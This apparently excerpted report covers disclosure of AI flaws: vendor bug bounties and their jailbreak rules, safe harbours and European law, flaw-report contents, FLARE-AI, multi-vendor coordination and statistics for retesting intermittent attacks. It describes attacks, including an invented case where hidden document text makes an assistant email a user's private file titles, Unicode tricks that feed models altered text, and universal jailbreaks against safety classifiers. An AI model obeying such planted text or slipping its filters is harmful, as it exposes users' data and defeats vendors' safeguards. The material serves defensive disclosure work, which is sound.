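In December 2018, Tripadvisor became the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its policy, in order to exclude it. Piao and colleagues say that Asana, which makes work-management software, began considering prompt injection in 2020, but that date looks doubtful because the term only came into use in 2022. Few policies changed before 2023, when seven companies made AI-related updates. At least twenty did so in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Over half of the changes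 concerned which products or failures were in scope.

### Incidents, research and what policies cover

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and with papers from four security conferences. They count 260 papers in their summary but 359 in their description of the method.

Policies generally came later than both. For example, researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was shorter for attacks on chatbots. The delay may matter less than it appears to, since a vendor could have accepted AI reports under its general terms or tested for the same problems itself.

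The failures that the policies covered also differed from those reported in the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and adversarial examples, which accounted for less than 10% of incidents. The academic papers also tended to focus on technical attacks.

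Some of this mismatch comes from the data. Journalists, whose reports fill much of the incident database, are more likely to notice a chatbot's racist answer than a data leak that the vendor quietly fixed. Security conferences publish papers about security. But 5% is low enough that better data would probably not eliminate the mismatch. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least give safety problems a dedicated channel and track them, but don't ask vendors to accept all these reports into their bounties.

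The study's main limitation is that it covers only vendors' written policies, so it cannot show how often vendors act on reports. It also leaves out private programmes and internal testing. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and several have changed since.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has moved furthest from the position that Piao and colleagues recorded. In March 2026 it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm without being security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that takes over a user's agent (an AI system that acts on the user's behalf) and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents, outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans.

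OpenAI's staff can move a report between this programme and the older security bounty, so a finder who picks the wrong one should not have to start again. The 50% rule gives finders a clear but strict target. An email attack that works one time in ten would not meet it, but could still harm many people if the attacker sends enough messages.

General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI runs a private programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, and has raised its reward for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, from $25,000 to $50,000. Since November 2026, its security bounty has offered up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

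Anthropic divides its programmes in a similar way. Its public bounty covers its infrastructure and code, and its policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. Finders can email those to a separate address. Even for software, the distinction between what is in and out of scope can be subtle. For example, if a user lets the coding tool Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. On the same day as the May policy, Anthropic (2026) closed an older, unpaid programme and directed its users to the bounty.

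Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks under a separate scheme, its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted applicants get free access to a model and try to defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to block dangerous requests and answers. They must get the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions in detail. Anthropic grades the answers and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It offered $15,000 in the first version of this test, in August 2024.

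Google launched a bug bounty programme for AI in October 2025, with a top base reward of $20,000, as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported. Bonuses can raise this to $30,000. Google had previously used a programme for "abuse risks", which it defined as features that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses them in an unexpected way. Researchers were confused about what that programme covered, so Google put its rewards for abuse and security problems into one table. Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not qualify on their own.

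Google's experience also suggests that AI reports need not be worse than others. In the first year of its AI bug bounties, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, according to Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led to a change, a similar rate to that across Google's reward programmes. Google had paid just over $50,000 for AI reports by the end of that year, and more than $430,000 by October 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

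Microsoft's programme centres on Copilot, its AI assistant, and pays up to $30,000. In 2025 the company added rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate-severity vulnerabilities, which had previously earned nothing (*Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program*, 2025). Microsoft rates AI vulnerabilities on a separate severity scale. Not every Copilot product has a permanent public bounty. Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot for a month in early 2026, but only for participants in a live hacking event.

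| Company | AI-related scope | Highest advertised reward | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security; agent hijacking and other safety risks; biological jailbreaks by invitation | $172,000 for security, with bonuses; $50,000 for a jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement in earlier biology bounties |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure and code; biological jailbreaks by application | $35,000 for a jailbreak | Written confirmation first; non-disclosure agreement for the jailbreak programme |
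| Google | Security and abuse problems in AI products | $30,000, with bonuses | Reasonable notice and time to fix |
| Microsoft | Vulnerabilities in Copilot products | $30,000 | Coordinated disclosure |

Companies also differ in their terms on publication. Google, whose slogan is "we buy bugs, not silence", requires finders to allow time for a fix if they want a reward, but does not try to control what they publish afterwards. Anthropic supports finders' right to publish under its public bounty, but asks them to tell nobody about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, although it also refers finders to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

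Anthropic's jailbreak programme is much stricter. Participants may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has dealt with it. This is understandable for a method of extracting instructions for biological weapons, but it creates a problem if the same method works on another company's model, because a participant would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning that company. Under the public bounty, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to stop finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere.

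Researchers can sometimes report flaws to a third party instead. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI applications, including Cursor and Copilot. It offers up to $15,000 for a way to make one of them run unauthorised code or commands.

### The argument over jailbreaks

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for Google's decision to exclude jailbreaks. First, jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Second, it is difficult to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a problem. Third, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. In a policy that Piao and colleagues quote, OpenAI similarly wrote that problems with a model's security are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

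Researchers have not accepted this. Brown and Jaycox summarise what they heard from academics and bug hunters as "do more", and acknowledge that jailbreaks do real harm.

The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session works well when someone gets a chatbot to swear, but badly for instructions on making a weapon, because the people at risk are not in the conversation. Vendors cannot promise a complete repair because the number of possible jailbreaks is unlimited, but they accept prompt injection reports even though they cannot promise one there either. Duplicates are a more practical difficulty. Two prompts may look different but rely on the same trick, and unless vendors check for this, they might pay a second time for a small change of wording.

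Anthropic and OpenAI partly address this problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks in one dangerous subject. A fixed set of questions gives every participant the same test, and a payment for one broad method is easier to justify than payments for thousands of individual prompts. However, this makes the scope very narrow. Someone who gets detailed help with fraud from Claude can email Anthropic, but the jailbreak programme offers them no reward.

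Google said in 2024 that it would give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and ways of classifying them. Its new programme in 2025 still excluded jailbreaks.

### Legal risk and safe harbours

Testing an AI system can get a researcher into trouble even if they report everything they find. The most immediate risk comes from the vendor's terms of service, which often forbid users to get around safeguards. A vendor that sees many dangerous-looking prompts may suspend the account without knowing that the user is a researcher. The researcher then can't continue the work if the model is available only through the vendor's service.

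Computer-misuse law is a more serious but less certain threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to a computer. The Act plainly covers breaking into a server, but it is less clear whether it covers typing a jailbreak into a chatbot that the researcher is allowed to use. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The instruction also concerns security flaws, so it offers less reassurance to a researcher testing a model for bias.

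A safe harbour reduces these risks. Anthropic, for example, promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy. Researchers must avoid other people's accounts and data, exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove it, and make no threats. But Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith ("in our sole determination"), and its promise does not mention suspending accounts. It is also unclear how far the promise covers jailbreak testing, which Anthropic invites by email but excludes from the bounty's scope. No vendor's safe harbour can bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher touches.

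In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. They wanted both to cover research on safety and trustworthiness as well as security. They also objected to companies alone deciding what counts as good faith and who gets access, because a company could then favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

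Criminals might pretend to be researchers. That risk is a good reason to set conditions, such as requiring researchers to register in advance, but a weaker reason to leave the final decision with the company. An independent reviewer could check researchers' credentials and hear appeals.

Piao and colleagues' figures imply that about a fifth of the vendors in their sample offered some form of safe harbour by 2025. They found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI make an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, which helps researchers whose prompts would otherwise break the rules.

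In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. HackerOne already had a "gold standard" safe harbour for security research, which Anthropic's older programme included. In HackerOne's records for Anthropic's current bounty, the fields for both standards are blank, so researchers taking part should rely on the wording of Anthropic's own promise.

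### How European laws differ

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to bypass a security measure and access a computer system without authorization, at least in cases that are not minor. Each country decides how to treat researchers who do this in good faith. The NIS2 Directive gives national CSIRTs a role in coordinating disclosure but does not give researchers EU-wide immunity.

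Belgian law gives finders an unusually strong safe harbour. Since February 2023 they have been able to look for vulnerabilities in systems in Belgium without the owner's permission, if they meet certain conditions. They must not intend fraud or harm, and may do only what is necessary to confirm the vulnerability. Under the current version, in a law of April 2024, they must send a short notice to the owner and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of the discovery, followed by a full report within 72 hours. They also need the centre's agreement before they publish. A finder who misses these deadlines, for example by taking a week to write a careful report, could lose the protection.

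The Netherlands relies on the judgement of prosecutors and courts. Hacking is an offence there whatever the motive, but the Dutch prosecution service has published guidance on coordinated disclosure, most recently in 2020. Prosecutors consider whether the finder served an important public interest, went no further than necessary and could have used a less intrusive method. A finder who follows the vendor's disclosure policy can normally expect not to be prosecuted. The Dutch approach is more flexible about timing than Belgium's, but a finder cannot be sure of the outcome beforehand if the vendor has no policy.

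Both countries wrote their rules for intrusion into computer systems. The rules can help a researcher who uses prompt injection to reach a private database, but they do much less for one who asks a chatbot thousands of questions to measure its bias, because that researcher may not have committed an intrusion offence. The second researcher risks losing their account, which neither country's rules oblige the vendor to keep open.

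## Writing a report and reaching everyone affected

A security team can often confirm a fault in ordinary software from a version number and a few steps. It usually needs more information to confirm one in an AI system, because the behaviour depends on chance, on settings the finder may not have noticed and on a model that may have changed since the finder tested it. CSET argued that defenders can often find a software vulnerability without exploiting it but seem less able to do so with a trained model. Reports about machine learning therefore need a working demonstration more than most other vulnerability reports do.

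### What a usable report contains

| Item | Why the vendor needs it |
|---|---|
| Product, model and version | One model name can cover several versions that behave differently |
| Access route | A website, a programming interface and another company's product may each add their own instructions and filters |
| Date, time and session identifier | The vendor may have changed the model since, and the identifier leads staff to the right logs |
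| Settings | Tools, memory and the amount of randomness can decide whether an attack works |
| Full inputs and outputs | Staff have to rerun the exact text, and a cropped screenshot may omit the part that matters |
| Attempts and successes | One success may be luck, and one failure to reproduce it proves little |
| Expected behaviour | Staff can see which policy the system broke |
| Impact | The vendor has to know who could suffer and how badly before it can decide how fast to act |
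| Whether the flaw is public, and who else knows | If attackers can already read about it, the vendor has less reason to wait |
| Contact details | Staff can ask questions and agree a publication date |

Finders often don't say how they accessed the AI system. "Claude leaked a file" may refer to any of several Claude models, with or without extended thinking, on Anthropic's website or inside a coding tool such as Cursor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers need these details, along with the user's location, which may affect which laws apply. Most reporting forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

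Of the forms Longpre and colleagues examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the flaw is public. Vendors and coordinators told the researchers that they need this information to set priorities, so a finder should volunteer it.

It helps to describe the impact on both individuals and society, because the two can differ. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to any one of them but a lot across millions. An outside finder usually can't tell whether the training data or the vendor's hidden instructions produced an answer, and listing the cause as "unknown" is more useful than guessing.

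For flaws that are not security vulnerabilities, whether a report is valid may depend on the number of attempts. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, organisers tested the process that Cattell and colleagues had proposed, and participants had to prepare statistically valid reports.

The short report below is about Wren, an invented assistant. Wren is built into Larkspur, an online document service, and runs on Tern, another company's model.

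> *Summary.* Hidden text in a shared document makes Wren email the titles of the user's private files to an outside address. *System.* The finder used Wren in the Larkspur web app with a business account in the United Kingdom. The settings page lists the model as Tern 2.1. *Dates.* The tests ran on 9 and 10 November 2026, and the session identifiers are attached. *Settings.* Wren had its default settings, which let it send email without asking. Memory was off, and each attempt used a new conversation. *Steps.* The finder shared the attached document from one test account with a second, then asked Wren to summarise it from the second account. The encrypted attachment holds the document, the exact request and all outputs. *Expected behaviour.* Wren should summarise the document and send nothing. *Results.* Wren sent the titles in 14 of 40 attempts. It sent nothing in 40 attempts with the hidden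 text removed. With "ask before sending" switched on, it drafted the email in 6 of 20 attempts and sent none. *Impact.* Anyone who can share a document with a user can learn the titles of that user's files. Both test accounts belonged to the finder and held only invented files. Whether the contents can leak too is unknown. *Disclosure.* The problem is not public, and the finder has informed no other organisation. A conference talk is planned for 12 February 2027. Other products use Tern 2.1, but the finder has not tested them.

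The 40 attempts without the hidden text show that Wren doesn't just send such emails now and then. The 20 with confirmation switched on point to a change Larkspur can make to the default setting on the first day. The attack text is in a separate encrypted file, so staff can forward the summary without spreading a working exploit. The last line of the report complicates disclosure, because the makers of those other products may also need to know.

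### FLARE-AI

A finder in that position may currently have to fill in a different form for every organisation. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) called for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, and for broad disclosure programmes with safe harbours. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected, because jailbreaks and other flaws often affect several companies' systems. In July 2026, many of the same people released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website intended to provide the reporting form and the infrastructure.

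Its designers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd was the shortest, with 7 fields, and the MITRE ATLAS form was the longest, with 53. Many fields were optional, and the number of required fields ranged from 4 to about 20. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had some process for sharing them with other organisations. However, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

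From June to August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, coordinators, bounty platforms and universities. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients of reports wanted a detailed one. Some security researchers used a prototype to report real flaws they had already found. The designers then made several small but sensible changes, such as renaming the field "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the old label sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter.

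The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers sort the report into one of four types (incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions come next. A medical chatbot that might give a wrong dose, but has not hurt anyone and has no weakness an attacker could exploit, would be a hazard, so its reporter would not have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter with more information can fill in up to 30.

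FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A second version, in JSON-LD, also records how the pieces relate, so a program can identify which developer's model a report concerns and match it with other reports about that model. With these files, vendors don't have to retype emails into their tracking systems, and FLARE-AI can convert one report into the formats that different recipients use.

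The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, since the website keeps no copy by default. They can also have FLARE-AI send the report to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases, and it suggests recipients based on their answers. One possible recipient is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, where staff review the report with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they arrange disclosure to the affected vendors if the report warrants it, and can issue CVE IDs.

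Sending a report to everyone at once is convenient but can be a mistake. A public incident database should not receive the same details on the same day as a vendor whose product is still unpatched. Longpre and colleagues describe controls that give databases only the public information and developers the full report, but the reporter still has to consider who should hear first.

Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws, or whether it helps vendors sort and fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. Their sessions with researchers helped identify confusing words and missing options in a prototype, but did not measure reporting rates. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. An easier form could also bring in more poor reports, which have already led Google and GitHub to restrict their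 bounties. Companies that ignore reports can still ignore well-formatted ones.

### Material that is illegal to possess

The third opening question exists because a finder can commit a crime by collecting evidence. In many places, possessing or sending child sexual abuse material is illegal whatever the reason, and the ban can cover AI-generated images. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance about such material.

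If the reporter answers yes, FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission and directs them to specialised authorities. During the consultation, child safety organisations named the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain as suitable bodies. Contrary to the usual advice about evidence, a finder should not rerun the prompt to count successes, save the output or attach it to an email.

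The drawback is that the developer may not learn that its model produces such material. The child safety organisations suggested a second, sanitised report that would identify the model and the type of problem without including prompts or images. Some also wanted to remove its free-text boxes, in case a reporter described too much. FLARE-AI's designers chose the stricter rule, which protects reporters better but depends on the authorities to alert the developer.

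### One flaw, many vendors

A transferable flaw, which works against the models or products of several vendors, creates problems that no reporting form can solve. The vendors need different amounts of time to fix it. One that hosts its own model may be able to add a filter within a day, while another has to retrain a model or wait for customers to install an update. If the first vendor publishes when it is ready, attackers can try the method on the second. If everyone waits for the slowest vendor, that vendor controls the timetable and users of all the products remain exposed. Even an unannounced fix can draw attention to the flaw, since someone who notices that a prompt has stopped working on one chatbot may try it on another.

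The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who know. Suppose that each organisation in a case has a 2% chance, an invented figure, of leaking the details, independently of the others. The risk is then 2% with one vendor and 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%, with 19. This increase is why coordinators hesitate to tell everyone who might be affected.

Nicholas Boucher's *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024) describes what happened when he and his colleagues at the University of Cambridge twice tried to warn many vendors about related flaws.

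The first attack, called Bad Characters, relied on the way computers store text. Some characters are invisible, some look identical to others, and some reverse the order in which letters appear on the screen. An attacker can add them to a sentence so that it looks unchanged to a human reader but a language model receives something quite different. This could hide abuse from a filter or make a translation wrong. The researchers notified contacts at the companies whose systems they had broken. The Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, gives the number of companies as four and discusses the disclosure in *Talking Trojan* (2022) and other posts. More than two years later, virtually nothing had changed, except that Google Translate had become resistant to invisible and lookalike characters, though not to reordering.

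The second attack, Trojan Source, used similar tricks on program code, so that the computer would run a different program from the one a human reviewer saw. Between 25 July and 4 August 2021, the researchers reported it to 13 companies and open-source organisations. They set publication for 1 November, 99 days after the first report. Five recipients took reports through a bounty platform, four through their own web forms and four by email, three of whom required encryption. The platforms replied quickly but often closed the report because it did not resemble a familiar type of vulnerability. Asking for a vendor employee to look at it usually restarted the case.

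Answering questions was a full-time job for weeks. In September the researchers turned to CERT/CC, which added more vendors, bringing the total to 19. A closed mailing list for makers of Linux systems limited secrecy to 14 days, so it received the report on 18 October, two weeks before publication. The researchers later searched GitHub and found that two recipients had experimented with the attack in public code during the embargo.

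GitHub, the Rust project and many others released fixes or warnings when the attack became public. Some refused, including the Java team, which closed the report as "Not a Bug". The developers of Julia, another programming language, had not been sent the report and fixed the problem after reading about it.

Boucher suggests several reasons why AI vendors might be worse at fixing vulnerabilities. Retraining a large model is expensive, data scientists are less used to urgent patches than people who build operating systems, and a company's security and language teams may each expect the other to act. The cost of retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the defences he proposed was to clean the text before it reached the model, which does not require retraining.

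The two disclosures also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The researchers relied on personal contacts for Bad Characters, but for Trojan Source they had formal reports, a fixed date, CERT/CC's help, CVE IDs and much more press coverage. Boucher noticed that vendors paid more attention once he added the IDs to his messages, even though MITRE had issued them within a day, apparently without judging whether the flaw was real. A finder with a transferable AI flaw should therefore probably use the formal route from the start, even if the vendors' response is uncertain.

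Bug bounties work against this advice. Nine of the first 13 recipients offered them, and five of them paid a total of $11,232. But vendors typically pay nothing for a report that reaches them through CERT/CC, so finders have a reason to tell the paying vendors first and everyone else later. Boucher recommends that bounties cover coordinated reports too.

### How CERT/CC handles a case with many vendors

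CERT/CC runs these cases on a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, the finder submits a form and receives a tracking number. Coordinators can ask questions before deciding whether to accept the case. If they accept it, they add the affected vendors, who receive an email and can log in to a shared discussion.

Everyone in the case can see who else is taking part and read the same posts. CERT/CC explains that vendors who join late can also read earlier posts, and that participants can send private messages only to the coordinators. Each vendor marks itself as affected, unaffected or unknown and can add a statement. CERT/CC usually circulates a draft of its public notice, and the case page shows the expected publication date. The parties can agree on a disclosure period other than CERT/CC's usual 45 days.

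A shared case in VINCE would have spared Boucher most of his correspondence, and some vendors had asked him to use VINCE so that they could work on fixes together. Sharing a case also makes it easy for rivals to learn about one another's weaknesses. A vendor that hears about a case from someone already in it may ask to join, which helps CERT/CC reach companies it had not thought of but shows that participants tell outsiders about cases. CERT/CC's *For Vendors* warns that an anonymous reporter may have no VINCE account and that CERT/CC may have no way to contact them, so a vendor with a question may never get an answer.

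The US government also uses VINCE. Idaho National Laboratory handles vulnerability reports for CISA, and its analysts prefer to use VINCE to communicate with finders and vendors. The analysts first search CVE records and old cases to check that a flaw is new (Bean, 2026, *Insights into the CVD Process*). This check is harder for jailbreaks, which rarely have CVE IDs.

In VINCE, people coordinate by logging in to one organisation's website. Householder (2022), in *Designing Vultron*, proposed a protocol, or set of shared rules and messages, that would let different organisations coordinate through their own systems. Vultron models a case as three connected processes:

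- *The report.* Each participant receives it, judges whether it is valid, then accepts it, defers it or closes it. One vendor may have finished while another is still checking.
- *The embargo.* The participants share one embargo, which someone proposes and the others accept, reject or ask to revise.
- *The vulnerability.* The model records whether the vendor knows about it, has a fix ready and has deployed it, and whether the public knows, an exploit is public or attacks have begun.

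Vultron's rules link the three, so participants should end the embargo if the vulnerability becomes public or attacks begin. If they propose different dates, they should preferably accept the earliest and then negotiate an extension, on the principle that a short embargo is better than none. This is a simpler way to handle conflicting deadlines than a long argument by email, but the protocol can't make a vendor accept the result. Its "fix ready" status is also either yes or no, which suits a software patch better than a filter that reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5%.

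CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon also set up its AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, mainly to serve defence and national security organisations. Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described the team's first six months in a 2024 conference talk, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Their first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and that existing security procedures should be adapted to AI rather than replaced. The team had found problems throughout AI systems, not only in the models. The systems' complexity made triage and diagnosis harder, and good tools for finding vulnerabilities did not yet exist. As a result, the team needed machine-learning specialists alongside network engineers and database administrators.

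The lessons came from a conference talk about a new team. The talk gave no count of cases, and McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. The lessons fit a tampered model file well, since an ordinary security team would recognise it as a vulnerability. They are less helpful for a jailbreak, where the vendors may not agree that anything needs fixing. McIlvenny said in 2026 that a person who finds a problem in one model doesn't usually check whether other vendors' products share the weakness, so someone else has to. This applies to both tampered files and jailbreaks.

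### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose that an independent organisation do this for jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave has personal contacts at many of the companies, and says they listen but dispute how severe his findings are and set their own timetables.

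Their clearing house would accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked. It would grade the reports against one public standard, with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the companies provide, and release figures on how common jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them.

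The strongest reason for such a body is that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks may stop finders from warning other companies. The jailbreaks that threaten the most models may therefore be the hardest to report. A company can do without such terms, as Anthropic showed in 2026 when it set up an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can take part without signing an agreement, and participants are free to tell other vendors.

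Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies leave reports unanswered because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them. They cite a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's since-withdrawn support for a bill to limit liability. Neither shows that a company has ignored a report for this reason, and outsiders could not distinguish this motive from a lack of staff. If they are right, their proposal would increase the legal risk, because a dated report from an independent expert body would be even better evidence for a plaintiff. Companies that fear lawsuits would have little reason to join unless the law required it or offered them some protection.

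They do not name an organisation to run the clearing house. CERT/CC is an obvious candidate because it has the experience, already receives reports from FLARE-AI and does not sell AI models. But it depends on US government funding, which might deter developers in other countries, and it would need specialists who can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous. According to Carnegie Mellon University, recent US government initiatives have called for an AI cybersecurity clearing house. However, a clearing house that handles software vulnerabilities might not accept jailbreaks.

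The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is another possibility. It has already arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information. However, outsiders cannot tell how much the members use it, and the Forum would be judging the companies it answers to. A new non-profit that took money from those companies would also have a conflict of interest, though a milder one.

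The companies would also have to decide what to tell their rivals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to share jailbreak data and methods of defence, including collections of examples for training filters. This would help a company that had not yet seen an attack. But a detailed jailbreak can show how a competitor's filter works and where it is weak, and a company might advertise how its own filter compares. The clearing house could reduce this risk by testing each model itself and giving each company only its own result. Companies would learn less from one another, but they might be more willing to take part.

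A central collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any system that gathers flaw reports in one place. FLARE-AI avoids much of the danger by not storing reports, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks and coordinates repairs would have to keep reports for a while. VINCE shows every post to every participant, which would be unsuitable for posts containing instructions on making a weapon. Checking researchers' identities would keep out some criminals, but also people who will report only anonymously.

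Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask companies to rewrite their non-disclosure agreements so that finders can warn governments and other affected vendors, while keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic could do that for their existing programmes now, which would provide some of the benefit without a new organisation.

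## Checking and ranking reports

Triage begins with an attempt to reproduce the finder's attack. In ordinary software, one attempt is often enough to confirm or reject the report. With an AI system, the vendor may fail twenty times to reproduce a real attack and wrongly conclude that the report is false. After a fix, twenty failed attempts may also wrongly convince the vendor that the problem is gone.

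### Reproducing a failure that happens only sometimes

The vendor's staff recreate the finder's conditions as closely as they can and start a new conversation for each attempt. They should decide beforehand what counts as a success, because ambiguous answers are easy to reinterpret afterwards. They should also run the same requests without the attack text to learn how often the failure happens on its own.

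Suppose an attack works 3% of the time. Each attempt fails with probability 0.97, so 20 attempts all fail with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. An engineer who tried the attack 20 times and closed the report if it never worked would wrongly close it more often than not. The engineer would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, since 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

Now suppose the staff don't know the true rate. They make 200 attempts and the attack works in 6, so the observed attack success rate is 3%. Another 200 attempts might have produced 3 successes or 10. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which copes better with small counts than the simplest textbook formula, is

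(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, this becomes (0.0396 ± 0.0255) / 1.0192, which runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

Even at a 3% success rate, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 50% or 96%. OpenAI's safety bounty would not cover this attack because 3% is below its 50% threshold.

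Someone should also check the six successes by hand, since there are few enough to make this practical. Vendors often use a second model to grade the answers, and if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, it will report about two successes in 200 runs for an attack that never works. Runs without the attack text also help show whether the attack has an effect. If 200 of those runs produced no successes, and the attack text made no difference, all six successes would occur in the runs with the attack text only about 1.5% of the time.

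### Retesting after a fix

The vendor adds a filter, reruns the attack 200 times and sees no successes. The filter has almost certainly reduced the attack's success rate, because an attack that still worked 3% of the time would have only a 0.2% chance of failing all 200 times.

Estimating how low the rate has fallen is harder. The usual approach is to find the highest rate, p, that would still have given 200 clean trials in a row 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound after n clean trials at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

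If each try has a 1.49% chance of success, an attacker with 50 tries has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. The clean retest therefore does not rule out that a persistent attacker would succeed more often than not.

The vendor can instead start from the risk it is willing to accept and work backwards. To keep the chance of any success in 50 tries to at most 5%, (1 − p)⁵⁰ must be at least 0.95, so the success rate p can be no higher than 0.1025%, or about one in 975. Supporting that bound requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.001025), or roughly 2,900, clean trials.

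| Clean trials after the fix | Upper bound on the success rate | Upper bound on the chance that 50 tries succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 53% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,900 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the attack works once during the retest, the vendor needs about 4,600 trials in total to support the same bound. It can't discard the failed run and start counting again, because a team that does this often enough will eventually get a clean run from a fix that doesn't work.

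A vendor can generate a few thousand short chatbot replies quickly. Running an agent that many times may be impractical if each task takes an hour, so the agent's vendor will have to accept a looser bound or limit what a successful attack can do.

### When the attempts are not independent

All of these figures depend on attempts being independent and the success rate staying the same, and neither is guaranteed.

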